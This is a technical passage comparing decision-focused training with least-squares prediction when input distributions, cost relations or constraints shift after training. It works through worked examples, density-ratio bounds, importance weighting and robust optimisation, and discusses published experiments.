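Covariate shift does little harm to a model that has learned the true average costs in each context. Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues prove in *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) that such a model leads to the best decision in every context when costs are linear. It therefore does not matter how often each context occurs. A driver who knows the average travel times in rain and in sunshine will still choose the right road when the rainy season starts.

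Decision-focused training has a similar guarantee. The excess regret at an input, the part a better model could avoid, is $\ell(h(x), \mu(x))$, which is never negative. If its average over the training distribution is zero, it is zero at almost every training input, so its average is also zero under any new mixture of those inputs. The guarantee requires only that the model class contain a perfect decision rule.

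The line $2x - 1$ in the two-road example is such a rule, and it has zero regret for any distribution of the weather between 0 and 2. The regret of the least-squares line depends on that distribution. It would rise from 0.013 to 0.157 if $x$ were always between 5/6 and 1, and drop to zero if $x$ were never in that range.

Schutte and colleagues show that, even with nonlinear costs, a single forecast can lead to the best decision if the solver would choose each permitted decision under some forecast. A shop that orders the amount of demand it forecasts meets this condition. With a flexible enough model, decision-focused training learns the 5/6 quantile of demand in each context, and those quantiles stay the same when the mix of contexts changes.

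### An offer to accept or decline

A misspecified model may have to trade off one context against another. Suppose a firm accepts an offer if its predicted cost is below 0, and declining costs nothing. Offers come from two contexts:

- In context A, $x = 1$ and the true cost is $-1$, so the firm should accept.
- In context B, $x = 5$ and the true cost is 2, so the firm should decline.

The model predicts a cost of $\theta x$. The firm accepts every offer if $\theta$ is negative and declines every offer if $\theta$ is positive, so the firm cannot be right in both contexts.

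Suppose B makes up 10% of the training data. Accepting everything has an average regret of $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, and declining everything has a regret of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Training on regret therefore picks a negative slope. Least squares picks

$$\theta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xc]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 10}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 25} \approx 0.03,$$

which is only just positive, but that is enough to make the firm decline everything.

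The two methods give different results because they weight the contexts differently. Wrongly accepting an offer from B adds 2 to regret, while wrongly declining one from A adds 1, so a case from B counts twice as much. The sign of the least-squares slope depends on the average of $xc$, to which each case from B contributes 10 and each case from A contributes $-1$. Least squares therefore switches to a positive slope when B exceeds 1/11 of the training data, while training on regret switches at 1/3. By direct calculation, SPO+ switches at 1/6. With 10% of the data from B, it leads to the same decisions as training on exact regret, but with 25% it leads to the same decisions as least squares.

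Now fix the two models trained with 10% from B and change the mixture at deployment:

| Share of B at deployment | Trained on regret (accepts all) | Least squares (declines all) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10% (as in training) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Once B's share passes one third, least squares has lower regret than the decision-focused model. At 80% B, the decision-focused model has eight times the regret of least squares. If the mixture shifts towards A instead, the decision-focused model's advantage in regret grows from 0.7 to as much as 1.0. Covariate shift can therefore help either method, depending on which context becomes more common.

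Adding an intercept removes both failures. The line $0.75x - 1.75$ passes through both points, so least squares finds it and has zero regret for any mixture. Training on regret may find a different line, but any line that is negative at $x = 1$ and positive at $x = 5$ also has zero regret for any mixture.

A drop in accuracy does not show whether a covariate shift harms decisions. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, describe an emergency room with two types of patient and a treatment in short supply. Patients of one type have outcomes that are very hard to predict, but they almost never need the treatment. If they become more common, the average prediction error rises, although there are fewer difficult decisions to make. The other patients are easier to predict, but their needs vary widely, so decisions may get worse as their share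 grows, even though predictions become more accurate on average.

### Guarantees from the density ratio

How much damage a covariate shift can do depends on how much more common an input becomes. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the inputs in training and deployment, and let $r(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ be their ratio. Suppose that $r(x) \le M$ everywhere and that the average costs $\mu(x)$ stay the same. Then

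$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h(x), \mu(x))] = \mathbb{E}_P[r(x)\,\ell(h(x), \mu(x))] \le M\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h(x), \mu(x))].$$

The inequality holds because excess regret is never negative. So excess regret grows at most $M$-fold, whichever way the firm trained its model.

The firm's decision-focused model reaches this bound. When B rises from 10% to 80%, $M$ is 8, and the model's regret rises from 0.2 to $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$. For least squares, the bound is $8 \times 0.9 = 7.2$, but the regret falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The bound therefore limits how large each model's regret can get, but we can't use it to predict which model will be better.

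We can also ask when the decision-focused model is certain to stay ahead. Let $m$ be the smallest value of the density ratio. The decision-focused model's excess regret is at most $M$ times its training value, and that of least squares is at least $m$ times its own. The order cannot change if

$$\frac{M}{m} < \frac{\text{excess regret of least squares in training}}{\text{excess regret of decision-focused training}}.$$

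In the example, the right-hand side is $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. When B's share reaches one third, the density ratio is 10/3 for B and 20/27 for A, so $M/m$ is also 4.5. A planner who knows roughly how far the inputs might shift can use this test before deployment, but it would be unreliable if regret were estimated from a small sample.

A correct model trained on limited data can also suffer from covariate shift. In Hu and colleagues' threshold problem, the inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 1, and a threshold that is off by $\theta$ has a regret of $\theta^2/2$. If the deployment inputs are uniform between $-0.1$ and 0.1, their density in that range is ten times as high, so a small threshold error has a regret of $5\theta^2$. This multiplies both methods' regret, and the absolute gap between them, by ten. Least squares still tends to have lower regret because it estimates the threshold more precisely.

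Squared error provides another guarantee. Regret is at most the diameter $D$ of the permitted set times the prediction error, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h(x), \mu(x))] \le D\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[r(x)\lVert h(x) - \mu(x)\rVert\big] \le D\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\lVert h(x) - \mu(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Since $\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)^2] = \mathbb{E}_Q[r(x)] \le M$, the first square root is at most $\sqrt M$. A density ratio of at most 100 therefore multiplies this bound by at most 10.

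This guarantee can hold even if the density ratio is unbounded. For example, if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and their mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, the ratio has no upper limit, but $\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)^2] = e^{\delta^2}$ is finite. The bound grows by a factor of 1.65 for a shift of one standard deviation and 90 for a shift of three.

The bound from squared error is useful only if the model's squared distance from the true averages is small. The line $10x - 9$ from the two-road example has zero regret, but its squared distance is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound is also not useful for the firm's least-squares model. With $M = 8$, it is about 3.2, which is more than the firm could lose on any single offer. A least-squares model that fits well has both this guarantee and the one based on regret, while a decision-focused model may have only the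 one based on regret.

Both guarantees become much weaker when one decision covers many people. Ren and colleagues point out that an emergency department allocates its resources among all the patients who arrive each day, so each case is a whole day's patients. If 20 patients arrive independently and each type of patient is at most 1.2 times as common as before, a particular combination of 20 can be up to $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ times as common. Arrivals may also not be independent. During an outbreak, one patient with a respiratory illness makes others more likely, which can change the day's decisions even if the share of such patients over the year stays the same.

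### Reweighting the training data

If the planner knows the density ratio, training can aim at the deployment mixture directly. Importance weighting multiplies the loss of each training case by $r(x_i)$. The weighted training loss is then, on average, equal to the deployment loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)\,L(h(x), c)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[L(h(x), c)].$$

The loss $L$ can be squared error, regret or a surrogate. The identity requires covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of costs given an input stays the same. The planner can estimate $r$ from the inputs alone, without waiting for new costs.

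For the firm that expects 80% of its offers to come from B, each training case from B gets a weight of 8 and each case from A gets a weight of 2/9. Both methods then choose a positive slope and have a regret of 0.2. If B's share will instead fall to 5%, weighting makes the least-squares slope negative and reduces that method's regret from 0.95 to 0.10.

The two methods can lead to different decisions even with weighting. If context B rises to 20% of inputs, weighted least squares still declines everything, with a regret of 0.8, while weighted regret training accepts everything, with a regret of 0.4. The weights correct the mixture of inputs, but squared error still gives context B too much influence on the slope.

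Weighting increases variance, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. A common rule of thumb is that $n$ weighted cases are worth about $n/\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)^2]$ unweighted ones. When B's share rises from 10% to 80%, 1,000 training cases are worth about 155. If B had made up 1% of the training data, they would be worth about 16.

Suppose the firm has 100 past cases, of which 10 are from B, and the observed costs vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 5. Weighted regret training accepts everything if the estimated cost of doing so is below zero. The true cost at deployment is 1.4, but the estimate has a standard error of 1.27. If the noise is Gaussian, the firm wrongly accepts everything about 13% of the time. Weighted least squares gets the sign wrong about 11% of the time. If the 100 cases came from the deployment mixture instead, regret training would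 wrongly accept everything only about 0.25% of the time.

Weighting is most useful when the model is misspecified and the shift is moderate. If the model class contains the true average costs, unweighted training leads to the right decisions given enough data, and the weights mostly add noise.

A similar method exists for label shift, in which outcome frequencies change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) describes estimating the new outcome frequencies and reweighting the training loss accordingly. Weights based only on the inputs would not correct for label shift, because it usually also changes the relation between inputs and outcomes.

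### When the relation itself changes

Under conditional shift, both kinds of training have learned an outdated relation. Even a predictor that exactly matches the old averages $\mu_P(x)$ now has an excess regret of

$$\ell(\mu_P(x), \mu_Q(x)) \le D\,\lVert \mu_P(x) - \mu_Q(x)\rVert.$$

This regret is zero if the old and new averages lie in the same cone. Liu gives an example of a large but harmless change, raising the cost of one route by 5 under conditions in which the other route was already better. The shift is large by standard measures of the distance between distributions, but the best decision rule stays the same.

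Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* that both covariate and conditional drift can bias a predictor even if its training was optimal for decisions. Near a boundary, where two options cost almost the same, even a small bias can change the decision, but regret need not jump. If a road's average cost rises from 0.99 to 1.01 while the alternative costs 1, a driver who fails to switch loses only 0.01 per trip on average. Losses become large if the costs move well past the boundary or if small losses add up over many trips.

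The two-road example shows how conditional shift can reverse the ranking. Suppose roadworks add 0.2 to the cost of the second road in all weather. The driver should leave that road at $x = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ instead of 1. The decision-focused driver still switches at 1 and has a regret of 0.0052. The least-squares driver switches at 5/6, which is slightly too early, and has a regret of 0.0016. If the second road's cost falls by 0.2 instead, the driver should switch at about 1.10. Regret is then 0.0048 for decision-focused training and 0.035 for least squares.

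The two methods have equal regret when the second road's cost rises by 17/108, or about 0.157. With a larger rise, least squares has lower regret, because its original error happened to be in the same direction as the later shift in the best switching point. If the least-squares line had crossed 1 too late instead of too early, a rise in cost would have increased its disadvantage.

The lines $2x - 1$ and $10x - 9$ still lead to the same road in all weather, so they have the same regret however the costs change. A predictor with lower squared error is therefore not automatically safer under conditional shift. Accurate forecasts may still help a planner notice the change, because their errors were small before it and an increase stands out.

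Conditional shift can also change which model has lower regret without changing any of the best decisions. Suppose the cost of an offer in context A rises from $-1$ to $-0.2$, while B still makes up 10% of offers and costs 2. The firm should still accept A and decline B. The decision-focused model, which accepts everything, still has a regret of 0.2. But the regret of least squares falls from 0.9 to 0.18, because wrongly declining an offer from A now costs much less. The harm from a shift therefore depends on both whether the best decisions change and how much the existing mistakes cost afterward.

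### Inputs that training never covered

Neither density-ratio guarantee holds under support shift, because the ratio is infinite for inputs absent from the training data, and no finite weight can make up for the missing cases. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) note in *3D-Learning* that robust training methods built on such ratios miss these shifts for the same reason.

The firm's model with an intercept can go wrong when offers start to arrive from a third context, with $x = 3$. The least-squares line $0.75x - 1.75$ predicts a cost of 0.5 there, so the firm declines. Training on regret only requires the line to cross zero between $x = 1$ and $x = 5$. If it crosses at $x = 4$, the firm accepts. SPO+ requires a larger margin at the two training points, but it also allows a crossing anywhere between them.

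If the true cost at $x = 3$ is 0.5, least squares is right, and a decision-focused line that crosses zero at 4 has a regret of 0.5. If the true cost is $-0.5$, the firm should accept, and least squares is wrong. Both cases are consistent with the training data. Least squares uses the size of the costs to locate the crossing, while regret uses only their signs. This gives least squares an advantage, but only if the true cost follows a straight line between the two training points, where there are no data.

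A partial guarantee is still possible if only a few inputs are new. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the deployment inputs lies outside the training support, and no decision there can have an excess regret above $L$. If the density ratio for the remaining deployment inputs is at most $M$, and their average costs have not changed, then

$$\text{excess regret at deployment} \le (1-\eta)\,M \times (\text{excess regret in training}) + \eta L.$$

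If 2% of days have unprecedented weather and the worst route takes 60 minutes longer than the best, those days can add at most 1.2 minutes to the average regret. This bound is the same for both methods, so it gives no reason to expect one of them to extrapolate better.

New outcomes matter less than new inputs when the objective is linear. A travel time longer than any in the training data affects the best route only by changing the average travel time. If the average for each input stays the same, so does the best decision.

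### Experiments on shifted data

Few experiments have trained the same predictor with both decision-focused and prediction-focused methods and then tested it under a distribution shift. When Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues wrote *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2023), they knew of no earlier work that compared the robustness of the two kinds of training.

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons of the two training methods in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*. They trained models on four problems with 30 random seeds. At test time, an adversary saw each decision and changed the true outcomes in the direction that hurt that decision most, up to a fixed budget. The inputs stayed the same, so this was an adversarial form of conditional shift.

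The results for the standard versions of the two methods were as follows:

- For ordering hospital beds, where a shortage was worse than a surplus, decision-focused training led to significantly better decisions.
- For choosing the $k$ most useful resources, it also did significantly better. The model was linear although the true relation was cubic.
- For choosing websites on which to advertise, it tended to do slightly better.
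- For a stock portfolio, the notable gains came from versions of both methods that had trained against such shifts.

Decision-focused training had the higher prediction error on all four problems.

These results favour decision-focused training, but they do not establish that it copes better with shift itself. In the bed problem, the decision-focused model learned to overestimate demand because shortages were heavily penalised. Overestimating would help even without a shift, and it also leaves spare beds when an adversary raises demand.

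The resource problem is even less informative about shifts. If the planner picks exactly $k$ resources and the score is their total usefulness, an adversary with budget $\rho$ can lower the score of any selection by exactly $\rho\sqrt k$ by spreading the reduction evenly over the chosen resources. Since every selection loses the same amount, the gap between the two methods cannot depend on the budget. A misspecified linear model would already give decision-focused training an advantage without a shift, and this adversary would not change that advantage.

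The adversary also chooses a different shift for each model, based on that model's decisions. In practice, both models would face the same change in demand or travel times. A worst-case test cannot show how often such a change would favour one method or the other.

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) instead compares eleven decision-focused methods under small worst-case changes to the inputs. This tests how sensitive each method is to tampering with individual inputs, and only indirectly how it would respond to a change in the population. Wen and colleagues' tests on language-model workloads are closer to the conditions a deployed predictor might face.

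Capitaine and colleagues tested models that keep learning after deployment. In each of 5,000 rounds, a linear model predicted the costs of several items, the planner picked the item with the lowest predicted cost, and the model then updated itself on the true costs. The relation between inputs and costs changed every round. Over 10 runs, the researchers' two decision-focused methods predicted costs less accurately than updating on squared error but had lower average costs. Both methods also outperformed an online version of SPO+.

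In each round of this test, the parameter that determines the costs is half a fixed vector and half fresh random noise. The relation between inputs and costs therefore varies around the same centre without a lasting shift, and early rounds are as representative of the future as late ones. The true costs are also highly nonlinear while the model is linear, so decision-focused training could be expected to do well even if the relation were fixed. A closer test of the shifts analysed here would train both models on one period, freeze them, and compare their decisions in a later period with a different mixture of inputs or a lasting change in costs.

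## What happens when the decision problem changes after training?

When constraints, prices or objectives change, the training data remain valid, so accurate forecasts stay accurate. The change is mainly a risk for decision-focused models, because their training didn't correct errors that were harmless under the old problem but may matter under the new one.

The bound on regret from prediction error reflects this difference. If $T$ is the new set of permitted decisions and $D_T$ is its diameter, then

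$$\ell_T(\hat c, \mu) \le D_T\,\lVert \hat c - \mu\rVert.$$

The proof does not depend on the problem used in training, so accurate forecasts limit regret in every linear problem. Low regret on the old problem does not limit regret on a new one. A model with zero excess regret keeps it under covariate shift as long as no new inputs appear, but if the constraints change, the same model can in principle go from always choosing the best decision to always choosing the worst.

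The effect also depends on whether the change adds or removes decisions. A new option cuts into the cones of the old ones, so a forecast that used to share a cone with the true costs can end up in a different one. Removing options is harmless if the planner's choice and the best decision both remain available. But if the best decision is removed, the forecast has to lead the planner to the best remaining one, which training may never have required.

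### Two roads and a toll

Suppose a toll raises the cost of the fixed-cost road in the two-road example from 1 to 2.5. The second road still costs $x^2$ on average, so the driver should now switch to the fixed-cost road when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.581$. The table compares the least-squares line with three lines that had zero regret at the old price.

| Predicted cost of the second road | Switches roads at (new price) | Regret at price 1 | Regret at price 1.5 | Regret at price 2.5 |
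|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x - 2/3$ (least squares) | 1.583 | 0.013 | 0.012 | below 0.00001 |
| $x$ | never | 0 | 0.050 | 0.151 |
| $2x - 1$ | 1.75 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.023 |
| $10x - 9$ | 1.15 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.134 |

The line $x$ never reaches 2.5, so a driver who relies on it takes the second road in all weather, and the average cost is about 13% above the best achievable. Training on regret at the old price did not favor $2x - 1$ over $x$.

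SPO+ is only slightly more selective. By direct calculation, its margin requirement rules out a slope of 1, but every zero-regret line with a slope of at least 1.5 minimises it, including $10x - 9$.

The near-perfect result for least squares is partly luck. The least-squares line crosses the parabola at about $x = 0.42$ and $x = 1.58$, so it gives the exact switching point when the fixed road's price is about 0.18 or 2.49. For any price between about 0.36 and 1.98, $2x - 1$ still has lower regret than the least-squares line. Decision-focused training can therefore keep its advantage through a moderate price change, but only if it happened to produce a suitable slope.

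### Three changes of constraints

Lee and colleagues trained models on one set of constraints and tested them on another, using five random seeds and keeping the process that generated the costs the same. In the first test, the route originally ran from the top-left corner to the bottom-right of a grid of 40 roads. They changed it to run from bottom-left to top-right and reversed the vertical roads. The table gives normalised regret in percent before and after the change, and the mean squared error of the forecasts.

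| Training loss | Degree 2: before | After | MSE | Degree 8: before | After | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 4.59 |
| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 5.23 |
| DBB | 0.51 | 3.59 | 0.10 | 14.8 | 31.1 | 5.65 |
| Fenchel–Young | 0.18 | 9.38 | 1.78 | 5.2 | 32.3 | 5.64 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 9.38 | 0.31 | 4.4 | 43.4 | 6.24 |
| LAVA | 0.10 | 16.8 | 1.16 | 6.2 | 123.4 | 7.89 |

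Squared error did about as well on the new route as on the old one. At degree 8, SPO+ had less than a third of squared error's regret on the old route but three times as much on the new one. LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the best ones. PEAR came closest to squared error, with a gap of 7.4 points at degree 8. That is about 1.8 standard errors if the runs are independent, so it could be due to chance. The gaps for SPO+ and LAVA are much too large to be explained by chance.

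The second test used the 100-item packing problem, or knapsack. The models trained with a capacity of half the items' total weight, and Lee and colleagues then tested them at other capacities. These are the regrets in percent at degree 8:

| Training loss | Capacity 0.3 | 0.5 (training) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.25 | 2.29 | 2.04 | 2.73 |
| SPO+ | 1.98 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 3.07 |
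| Fenchel–Young | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 3.31 |
| DBB | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.85 | 4.26 |
| LAVA | 7.20 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 5.40 |
| PEAR | 1.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1.23 |

When the capacity fell to 0.3, every decision-focused method except LAVA still had much lower regret than squared error. Lee and colleagues say squared error degraded more in this test than in the route test. Its regret rose by 2.0 percentage points, more than any other method's except LAVA's, but its relative increase was the smallest, a factor of 1.9 compared with 2.0 to 5.3 for the decision-focused methods. At a capacity of 0.9, squared error outperformed every decision-focused method except PEAR.

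The third test used the portfolio of S&P 100 shares. The models trained without short-selling, which means selling borrowed shares to make money if their price falls, and the solver was then allowed to do it. Before the change, PEAR's regret was 85.4% and squared error's was 90.8%. With short positions of up to 10% of the portfolio in any one share, squared error did better, with a regret of 119.9% against 124.1% for PEAR. With a limit of 100%, regret was 138.3% for squared error, 153.4% for PEAR, 162.4% for QPTH and 167.6% for CvxpyLayers. These gaps are clearer than those before the change because the results varied much less between seeds. All the methods did badly in absolute terms, since a regret above 100% means that the chosen portfolios had a negative risk-adjusted return in total.

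PEAR's gains over the other decision-focused methods therefore persisted in all three tests, but its gains over squared error persisted only in the knapsack.

### Memorised routes, rankings and uncorrected errors

Lee and colleagues suggest that the other decision-focused methods memorised optimal paths instead of learning costs that transfer to a new trip. But those methods mostly had low regret on unseen cases of the original trip, so they had learned more than the routes in the training set. A more specific explanation is that the errors in their predicted costs cancelled on the original trip but not on the new one.

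A city block has one road along each side, and each road takes the same time to drive in both directions. A driver going from the top-left corner to the bottom-right can take the top and right roads or the left and bottom roads. If the model overestimates the top road's travel time by one minute and underestimates the right road's by one minute, the errors cancel and the driver still compares the routes correctly. A driver going from the bottom-left corner to the top-right can take the left and top roads or the bottom and right roads. The forecast is now one minute too high for the first route and one minute too low for the second, so the driver chooses the wrong route whenever the first is faster by less than two minutes.

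The forecasts' accuracy fits this explanation. At degrees 2, 4 and 6, the methods with the lowest prediction errors were squared error, PEAR and DBB, in that order. They also had the lowest regrets on the new route, in the same order. At degree 8, the two rankings differ only for DBB and the Fenchel–Young loss, whose prediction errors are almost equal. The rankings do not match perfectly at lower degrees either, perhaps because prediction error also counts errors of scale, which do not affect the choice of route on any trip.

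The portfolio result has a similar explanation. Without short-selling, the solver buys none of a share with poor prospects, even if its forecast return changes slightly. The projection in the regret gradient removes forecast errors that don't affect the decision, so training does little to distinguish a poor share from a terrible one. When short-selling is allowed, that distinction determines which shares to sell. Ranking the methods by prediction error gave the same order as ranking them by regret at every limit on short positions. But PEAR had 5 to 10 points less regret than QPTH despite being only marginally more accurate, so accuracy cannot fully explain the differences in regret.

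For the knapsack, Lee and colleagues propose that decisions depend on the ranking of the items' values, which decision-focused methods capture and squared error does not. This is plausible near the training capacity, but the decision depends only on the part of the ranking around the cutoff between packed and unpacked items. Suppose four equally heavy items are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 2, 1, 3 and 4. The mistake is harmless if the knapsack has room for two items, but if it has room for three, the solver packs the item worth 1 and leaves out the one worth 2.

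SPO+ had a third of squared error's regret at the training capacity but 12% more at a capacity of 0.9. This suggests that decision-focused training had not learned the whole ranking, because its advantage should then have lasted at every capacity. At degree 8, PEAR had the lowest regret at every capacity, although its squared prediction error was about a third higher than that of the model trained on squared error, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the results either.

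### Putting prediction error back

If the trouble comes from errors that training ignored, correcting some of them during training might help. PEAR does this in linear problems by restoring a little of the error that its projection removes, and it was the most robust of the decision-focused methods. But it also computes its gradient differently from the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the restored error. Lee and colleagues varied the amount of restored error only in tests without a shift. On the knapsack problem at degree 8, regret was 0.48% with none, 0.41% with a small amount and 0.65% with a large amount. On the route problem, the amount had no consistent effect. Repeating the constraint tests with and without the restored error would show whether it helps there.

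A more general method is to train on a weighted sum of regret and squared error. In the two-road example, even a tiny weight on squared error would break the tie between the zero-regret lines. Among the lines that equal 1 at $x = 1$, the one with slope $s$ has a squared error of

$$\frac{(s-2)^2}{3} + \frac15,$$

so training would choose $2x - 1$. At the new price its regret is 0.023, compared with 0.151 for the line $x$. A larger weight moves the line towards the least-squares one, which has some regret at the old price but almost none at the new one.

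Mixed losses often do well even when the decision problem stays the same. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* tested them on dividing a healthcare resource among patients. With a linear predictor, normalised regret was 19.3% after training on squared error, 22.9% after training on regret alone and 13.0% after training on a mixture of the two. With the largest neural network, regret alone and the mixture both reached 12.9%, but squared prediction error was 130 with the mixture and 270 with regret alone. Since the bound at the start of this section depends on prediction error, the more accurate model should be safer if the allocation rules change, although the study did not test this.

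The weights in a mixture of prediction loss and decision loss need to be chosen carefully. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that on an advertising problem, the gradient of the prediction loss (squared error) was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as that of the decision loss (regret), and often pointed in a conflicting direction. Weighting the two losses equally can therefore amount to training on squared error. All five fixed weightings they tried had higher average regret on the advertising problem than training on regret alone, but lower regret on packing problems than training on either loss alone.

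Jeon and colleagues instead rescale the two gradients to the same length and follow the direction halfway between them. This method gave the lowest or nearly the lowest average regret on all their problems, but the results varied so much between runs that many of the differences are uncertain. In one version, the influence of the prediction loss fades during training. That may be a disadvantage if the decision problem later changes, because the last updates are based almost entirely on regret under the old problem.

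*DFF* (2025) describes a related approach, which starts from an existing predictor and fine-tunes it on decisions while keeping its forecasts close to the original ones. If no forecast moves by more than $r$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\ell_T(\hat c, \mu) \le D_T\big(\lVert \hat c_{\text{MSE}} - \mu\rVert + r\big)$$

for any new problem $T$, where $\hat c_{\text{MSE}}$ is the original forecast. The planner can therefore choose how much protection to give up for lower regret under the current problem.

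### Training on many decision problems

A planner who knows the new constraints can retrain a decision-focused model on the old data, since those data are still valid. This is impractical if the problem changes every day, as it does for a courier with a new list of addresses each morning. Another option is to train one model on many problems at once.

*Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize* (Tang and Khalil, 2022) used one model to predict travel costs for several tasks on a network of 30 locations. Some tasks were to find the shortest path between two points, and others were to find the shortest tour of a set of stops. With 100 training cases, the models trained on squared error had the most accurate forecasts but significantly higher regret than the decision-focused ones. Adding squared error to SPO+, a decision-focused loss, consistently improved its results. The best results came from training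 on all the tasks at once, with squared error included and the loss weights adjusted during training to keep the tasks' gradients similar in size.

With 1,000 training cases, training on several tasks at once no longer had an advantage. Tang and Khalil tested the models on the tasks they were trained on, so their results show that one model can serve several known problems. They could have left some routes out of training to test whether the model would also do well on an unfamiliar one.

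The two-road example suggests what to expect as the range of problems grows. Let the forecast be $f$, the true average cost be $m$, and the fixed road's price $p$ be equally likely to lie anywhere between $a$ and $b$, a range that contains both $f$ and $m$. The driver chooses wrongly only if $p$ falls between $f$ and $m$, and then loses $|m - p|$. The average regret is

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\left|\int_f^m |m-p|\,dp\right| = \frac{(f-m)^2}{2(b-a)}.$$

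This is squared error multiplied by a constant, so training on regret over a wide, even spread of prices is the same as least squares in this example. For prices between $-1$ and 4, where a negative price means paying drivers to use the road, the average regret is 0.009 for the least-squares line, 0.020 for $2x - 1$ and 0.053 for the line $x$. If the planner expects prices to stay near 1, training only on prices in that range ignores errors that cannot matter at those prices, and decision-focused training can keep its advantage.

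Omniprediction research has the more ambitious aim of training a single predictor that performs well for many objectives, including ones chosen after training. For each objective, the predictor must do about as well as the best model in a comparison class. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, study forecasts that several decision-makers with different losses can share. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022), in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, also allow the constraints to be unknown during training, as long as the groups of people or cases that define them are known.

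This is a demanding standard. For every price $p$ between 0 and 4, some straight line has zero regret, so a predictor that matched the best line at each price would have to switch at $\sqrt p$ every time, which only the parabola does. An omnipredictor may therefore have to be more complex than any model in the class it competes with. Gibbs and Tibshirani note that one efficient method yields a complicated, randomised predictor, and they develop a more direct algorithm without the randomness. The theory also needs further development before it applies to route planning. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), for example, deals with single forecasts between 0 and 1, whereas the grid problem requires predicting 40 costs at once.

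## Can decision-focused training be made to withstand or follow a shift?

A planner who does not know which shift to expect can train against many possible shifts in advance, or keep updating the model if new data arrive after deployment. Researchers have developed decision-focused versions of both approaches. But both can also be applied to squared-error models, so if a robust decision-focused model beats ordinary least squares, the robustness alone may explain the improvement. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the robustness, an experiment needs to test both losses, each with and without robust training. Few experiments include all four combinations.

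### Training against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, starts from an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$, a collection of distributions near the training distribution $P$. It picks the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in that set:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal H}\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U}\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(h(x), c)\big].$$

The loss $L$ can be regret, a surrogate or squared error. Each model faces the distribution that is worst for that particular model.

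A common choice of $\mathcal U$ is every distribution within some Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\rho$ of the training data. If case $i$ has probability $p_i$ in training and $q_i$ under $Q$, the condition is $\sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/p_i) \le \rho$. Unless the set is so large that $Q$ can consist only of the very worst cases, the worst distribution has a simple form:

$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{L_i/\lambda}.$$

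Cases with a higher loss get more weight, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the weights more unequal. KL sets are easy to work with because, for a given model, the planner only has to find the $\lambda$ at which the divergence equals $\rho$.

With its one-parameter model, the firm that accepts or declines offers can only accept everything, with a regret of 2 on each offer from context B (10% of the training data), or decline everything, with a regret of 1 on each offer from context A. If the observed costs contain no noise, the worst distribution can only change the mixture of A and B. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst case for accepting everything multiplies each B case's weight by 2.57 and each A case's by 0.83, which raises B's share to 25.7%.

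| KL radius $\rho$ | Range of B's share | Worst regret if accepting all | Worst regret if declining all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% to 25.7% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 0% to 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0% to 69% | 1.38 | 1.00 |

Robust regret training produces a model that accepts everything if the training radius is at most 0.51 and declines everything if it is larger. If B's share then rises to 80%, a model trained with a radius of 1 has a regret of 0.2 instead of 1.6. But ordinary least squares also declines everything, so in this example hedging only makes decision-focused training as good as ordinary least squares after the shift. If no shift occurs, the model trained with a radius of 1 has a regret of 0.9, compared with 0.2 without hedging.

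Training for the worst case can also lead to the wrong decision under the shift that actually occurs. Declining everything is better whenever B's share is above one third, but a model trained with a radius of 0.4 would still accept everything if the share rose to 40%. This is because the objective compares accepting at a high share of B with declining at a share of zero, and these two mixtures cannot both occur.

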